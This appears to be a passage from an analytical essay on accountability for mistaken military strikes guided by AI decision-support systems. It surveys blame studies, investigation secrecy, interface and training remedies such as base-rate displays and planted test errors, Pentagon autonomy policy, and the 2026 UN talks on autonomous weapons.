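Surveys suggest that a machine's involvement can reduce or increase the blame people assign to a human. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people to judge a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to choose between attacking terrorists and protecting a child. More than 80% of those willing to judge the machines thought the attack should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed the human and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the human as part of a chain of command. The scenario involved a deliberate choice, so it is only indirect evidence about mistaken strikes.

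Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were willing to hold the machine responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), a civilian study, examined how people assign blame when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine kills a pedestrian. If only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less.

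An officer who approves a wrong recommendation from an AI decision-support system is closer to the driver in that last case, because both the human and the machine have made a mistake. If people judge strikes as they judge car crashes, they may pay too little attention to the software. But these participants read short, invented stories, whereas a military board hears evidence, knows the profession and may want to protect its own institution. An experiment could present serving officers with the same mistaken strike and vary only whether software or a human analyst made the recommendation, and whether the approver had time to check it.

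### What remains secret

The published records are too incomplete to show how consistently armed forces judge individuals. The Kunduz investigation ran to more than 3,000 pages, much of it classified, and CENTCOM withheld the names of all 16 people. In safety investigations, the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality to encourage them to speak openly, because only the people involved may know what happened. But this also means outsiders cannot compare those accounts with any later punishment.

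Releasing only some of the documents about an accident can also make it look more like one person's fault. The Air Force published a general's harsh reprimand of the pilot, Schmidt, and a federal judge later rejected his privacy claim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Readers cannot see what the Canadian board wrote about the coordination that might have warned Schmidt.

The Department of Defense refused to let GAO auditors interview the officers who had investigated and decided the Black Hawk cases, saying this would threaten the independence of military justice. GAO found no evidence that superiors had improperly influenced the decisions, but could not rule it out. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) recommended that the Army re-examine the disciplinary actions it had taken after an earlier friendly-fire incident, in the 1991 Gulf War.

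Outsiders could assess the Kunduz disciplinary decisions without knowing anyone's name. For each of the 16 people, they would need to know what information was available, how long the person had to use it, what the person did, and what penalty they received.

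## Design, training and rules meant to prevent forced errors

Most of the conditions behind the errors at Minab, on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries were fixable before anyone fired. The proposed remedies apply to the screen, the unit that uses it, or the offices that buy and test it. Few have a record in combat, so the case for them rests mostly on laboratory experiments, accident reports and calculations.

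### At the screen

An officer who sees a match score of 94% may well read it as a 94% chance that the target is genuine. But such a score often measures only how closely a building resembles the software's examples. The chance that a flagged building is a rocket workshop also depends on how many workshops there are to find. Suppose the software flags 90% of workshops and 2% of other buildings, and the armed force tries it first on a balanced set of examples and then in a real district:

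| | Trial | District |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 1,000 | 20 |
| Other buildings | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Workshops flagged | 900 | 18 |
| Other buildings flagged | 20 | About 40 |
| Share of flagged buildings that are workshops | 98% | 31% |

The software works equally well in both places, but most of its recommendations in the district are wrong because there are many more innocent buildings there for it to misjudge. A better display would show how often similar recommendations had been correct in that district. Seeing the software's confidence helped people in the *Engaging with AI* experiment. But a wrong figure could be worse than none, since the West Point cadets gave weight to a label that carried no information about accuracy.

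The force could estimate the system's error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of its recommendations before acting on them. If 10 out of 200 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%.

The age of the intelligence is easier to display, and Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab include flags for inconsistent information. However, the commanders in CNN's account already had warnings about old intelligence and set them aside. A stronger design would let old records expire, so that a target dropped off the list unless somebody renewed its record. With only a warning, the target stays on the list unless somebody acts to remove it. The expiry date should depend on the object, since a runway rarely changes use but a building in a town can change hands in a month. If 300 out of 1,000 targets had expired, renewing them at ten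 minutes each would take 50 hours. Hurried staff might also renew records in bulk without looking at them.

Another proposal is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This should stop the recommendation from influencing how they first interpret the evidence, but it does not stop them from deferring afterwards. Holbrook's participants answered first, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Neither that experiment nor the one at West Point included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first helps.

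Even so, answering first leaves a record of disagreements, which a unit can use to decide which recommendations to check. Suppose 5 out of 100 recommendations are wrong, and an officer judging independently is right 80% of the time. The officer will dispute 4 of the 5 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 95 correct ones. Checking all 23 for five minutes each would take just under two hours, compared with more than eight hours for all 100, and could catch four of the five errors. But an officer who has only the heat image that misled the software may dispute just one of the wrong recommendations, and the checks will miss the other four. The officer therefore needs separate evidence. The unit would also have to include some buildings that the software had not recommended, because otherwise the officer would know the machine's answer for every building on the list.

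A minimum review time would prevent a commander from imposing a 20-second limit to clear a backlog. If the approval button stayed inactive for five minutes, one officer could approve at most 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, compared with 1,440 at 20 seconds each. The experiments do not show how many more errors officers would catch. An officer could spend the five minutes staring at the same misleading image. The word "Verify" made no detectable difference to Skitka's students, and a timer may do no better unless the officer has something useful to do while it runs. A better design would keep the button inactive until the officer had opened the property record and a recent photograph.

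None of these delays suits a crew that may be under missile attack, so the rule would need an exemption for urgent targets. A busy unit would be tempted to call everything urgent. Someone outside the unit should therefore count how often it uses the exemption.

### In the unit

A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift would reduce fatigue and time pressure, but not necessarily the total number of errors. At the error rate in the bakery case, 1,000 unchecked approvals will produce about 50 mistaken attacks, whether one officer gives all the approvals or 25 officers give 40 each. The limit helps only if officers catch more errors when they have fewer targets. Research on attention makes this plausible, but the experiments described earlier did not measure it over a full shift. Dividing the approvals among 25 officers also means that each makes only about two mistakes, so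 nobody may notice the pattern unless someone adds up the figures.

The evidence for training is somewhat better, since Skitka's lesson reduced errors of commission. A unit could go further by planting known mistakes among the recommendations, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Wrong recommendations would then be more common, which should help people stay alert, and the unit could measure how many they catch. If officers found 45 out of 60 planted mistakes, the commander could estimate the catch rate at 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%.

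The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, such as a school still labeled as a military site, because a catch rate for obvious mistakes would be falsely reassuring. The unit would also need a reliable safeguard against firing on the planted targets, and the method is safest in an exercise.

The officer in the bakery case could already let a recommendation lapse, but that authority is of little use if a superior complains about every delay. A force could make a refusal take effect immediately and let others, whatever their rank, restore the target only if they have new evidence. Two shootdowns give some indirect support for this. An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown criticised the lack of "forceful backup". Nobody can tell whether a stronger right to object would have prevented either shot.

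Commanders can at least count how often officers refuse the system's recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and a unit has refused none of the last 1,000, its officers are not catching any errors. A high count is harder to interpret, because officers may be rejecting correct targets. Mistakenly refusing to strike a building usually causes some delay, but mistakenly refusing to fire at an incoming missile may lead to the loss of the ship.

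Devitt proposes two tools for finding out whether a military is "cooking" its good apples. The first builds on the critical decision method, an interview that takes people back through a difficult decision step by step. Devitt adds "decision responsibility" questions about who was morally responsible for the decision. Judging by her conditions for blame, an interviewer would need to learn whether the bakery officer understood what the score left out, had the means to stop the strike, and felt free to use them.

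Devitt draws on a declaration that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, including causal responsibility (what made an event happen), moral responsibility (who is answerable for it) and role responsibility (whose duty it was to act). The bakery officer helped to cause the deaths but may not be answerable for them. The clerk who had a duty to keep the property records accessible may never have heard of the strike, and an armed force that interviewed only the officer would not learn about the clerk's part.

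Her second tool adapts workplace health and safety. A military would look for cognitive and psychological risks in the way people work with AI, just as an employer looks for dangerous machinery. Unlike a disciplinary board's review, this assessment can take place before anyone dies. Operators may become detached from the decisions they approve, or feel overly responsible for a system of which they were only a small part.

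Both tools depend partly on operators' candor, and few operators will volunteer that they approve everything. Mosier's pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared, so interviewers should also compare the answers with computer logs. Neither tool can supply an error rate. They are most useful for finding conditions to test in a later experiment.

### In procurement and testing

Ding found that operators of American military systems often first saw a design when it was too late to change it. An armed force could instead have operators try a mock-up before the contractor has written most of the software. The mock-up can be simple, as the 1947 comparison of a dial with a counter showed. Testers should count errors, because operators may prefer a familiar display even when they make more errors with it. The main drawback is that the contract has to leave room for changes, which makes the price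 and delivery date harder to fix in advance. There is also little evidence, beyond the Kabul scheduling tool, that early contact with users would prevent mistaken attacks.

A test of the software alone measures how often its recommendations are wrong, but strikes on wrong targets also depend on how often officers approve the wrong ones. Measuring how often they do requires testing officers at the pace they will keep in war. Suppose officers catch 50% of wrong targets on one display and 80% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 40 wrong targets on each display, ideally spread over many officers. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each display would need about 800 recommendations. Testers could save time by making half of the recommendations wrong, but officers would then be much more alert than they would be with a reliable system. This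 shorter test is therefore likely to overstate how many errors officers will catch.

Tests should also include many schools, clinics and bakeries, especially ones close to military sites. Devitt describes an AI model that learned to predict serious Covid-19 partly from whether patients were lying down when scanned, because the sicker patients usually were. The model would have looked accurate in any trial where patients were scanned the same way. Similarly, software that has learned to associate heat and early deliveries with rocket workshops could pass a trial that includes no bakeries. Devitt warns that if engineers spend most of their effort on classifying military targets and little on protected objects, the system will not prioritize detecting civilians.

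### What American policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive. The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. All weapons go through testing, and the Department of Defense says that senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

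The Pentagon's 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Its list of possible causes, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), included human error and "human-machine interaction failures" as well as faulty code and cyberattacks.

But the directive classifies weapons by what they do once someone has activated them. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that an autonomous weapon can then select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a semi-autonomous one is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is neither, because it informs decisions and applies no force. Maven could therefore recommend the school in Minab without being an autonomous weapon, and the missile that hit it was flying to a target that people had approved.

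This is a sensible way to classify weapons, but it means that the stage where the Minab error began gets no extra review. Extending the review to all software used in targeting would be slow, since that could include maps and translation tools. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks targets, and require tests of how well officers detect its mistakes.

President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to change the directive, though for a different reason. His memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the text and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the danger of compressing tests or limiting human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he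 also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using recommendations from decision-support systems.

In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The 90-day deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

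Congress may add its own requirements. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the bill would require that people be able to supervise systems and intervene, and that systems record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

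These two provisions would supply evidence of what the operator could see and how often other crews met the same fault without firing, which was missing in many of the earlier cases. The draft also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for those tests by two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

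### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and produced a "rolling text". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of countries supporting negotiations based on this work grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

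The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

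The wording weakened on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, reports that the draft at about 2:00 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", whereas the ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate. The experts now have a more definite task than before, but any member can still block a binding result.

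A binding treaty might also do little about the errors in Gaza and Minab. The June 2026 rolling text, which Sari quotes, describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Lavender and Maven would fall outside that description as long as a human approved each target. A treaty on those terms could give an armed force a reason to keep an approver who has no time to check anything, since the approver's presence would keep the system outside the rules. To prevent this, negotiators would have to specify what the human must be able to see and do.

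### Where human judgement belongs

Bode and Watts described air-defence operators who have seconds to catch mistakes they cannot understand. One response is to apply human judgement earlier, when people design the system and decide whether to authorise its use. An engineer choosing what a display shows, or a commander choosing where a weapon may operate, can take weeks and consult lawyers. Responsibility would also rest with people who have real control. In Devitt's summary, Miller argues that commanders should limit the area and time in which a weapon may act, and add supervision where there are more civilians.

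Navies have worked roughly this way for decades. The Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can search for, track and fire at an incoming threat without operator input during the engagement. Sari notes that forces have mostly used such systems against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Operators therefore exercise most of their judgement in deciding when to switch the system on, and a human trying to approve each shot would often be too late.

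Sari's argument shows the limits of this approach as autonomous weapons spread to other targets and places. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object. Suppose an operator sends a drone to search for two hours for a certain type of rocket launcher. Before launch, the operator can study the area, review the sensor's test results and decide that such launchers are lawful targets. But they cannot verify in advance that the vehicle the drone finds 90 minutes later is a launcher and not a cement lorry, because nobody yet knows which vehicle it will find.

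The duty attaches to that particular vehicle, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet it when activating the weapon. By his account, the ICRC suggests instead that the operator must complete the verification before launch. This disagreement also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm. An attacker must know that the target is military before weighing the harm to civilians against the military gain, so an incomplete verification leaves that assessment incomplete.

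Supporters of upstream control can reply that tighter limits shrink the gap. If a civilian lorry that the drone could mistake for a launcher enters the area once every 50 hours on average, the chance of one arriving is about 4% during a two-hour search and about 0.3% during a ten-minute search. This is a good reply where commanders know the traffic, but limiting the search so tightly removes much of the advantage of a weapon that can wait and search.

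Sari's argument does not require a human to approve every shot either. Part of the verification has to happen after launch, but a machine might perform some of it. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that nobody may ever delegate legal assessments to a machine. A drone also carries far less computing power and information than a headquarters, so it may be able to match a shape without having access to the record that shows what the object is.

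Minab is a warning against relying on upstream judgement alone when using decision-support systems. The people who first listed the site as military may have been right at the time, but their judgement became wrong when the compound changed. Even a careful authorisation years earlier could not have revealed the playground, so somebody closer to the strike had to look at the site again.

Others think the debate gives human judgement too much credit, and that better machines would reduce mistaken attacks overall. People, not an AI system, chose the targets in the attacks on the Kunduz hospital and Ahmadi's car. Machines do not get tired or frightened, and a software correction can reach every copy, while an army has to train each new crew from the beginning. The clinicians who read knee scans made far fewer errors with AI than without it. Even Devitt, who worries about what these systems do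 to their operators, accepts that well-designed teams of humans and AI could make it easier to comply with international humanitarian law. If a machine made fewer mistakes alone than with a hurried human who overruled it, requiring the human's approval would lead to more deaths.

That argument is strong where someone has measured the error rates, but armed forces have published very little that would allow this comparison for targeting. Even with a lower error rate, a longer target list could produce as many errors in total. Software can also repeat the same error across many targets. Fifty officers working separately will make scattered mistakes, and some of the officers will recognise a bakery. But one faulty rule about heat and early deliveries could put every bakery in a city on the same night's list, and the force might not discover the fault until after the strikes.

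How much to rely on the machine depends on how much time there is to act. Against a missile that will hit a ship in 30 seconds, a well-tested machine may be safer than a person, and most of the useful human judgement has to come earlier. When the target is a building, there is usually time both to use an accurate machine and to check the target properly. If the machine saves an analyst six hours of searching, the force has time for a five-minute check of the property record.
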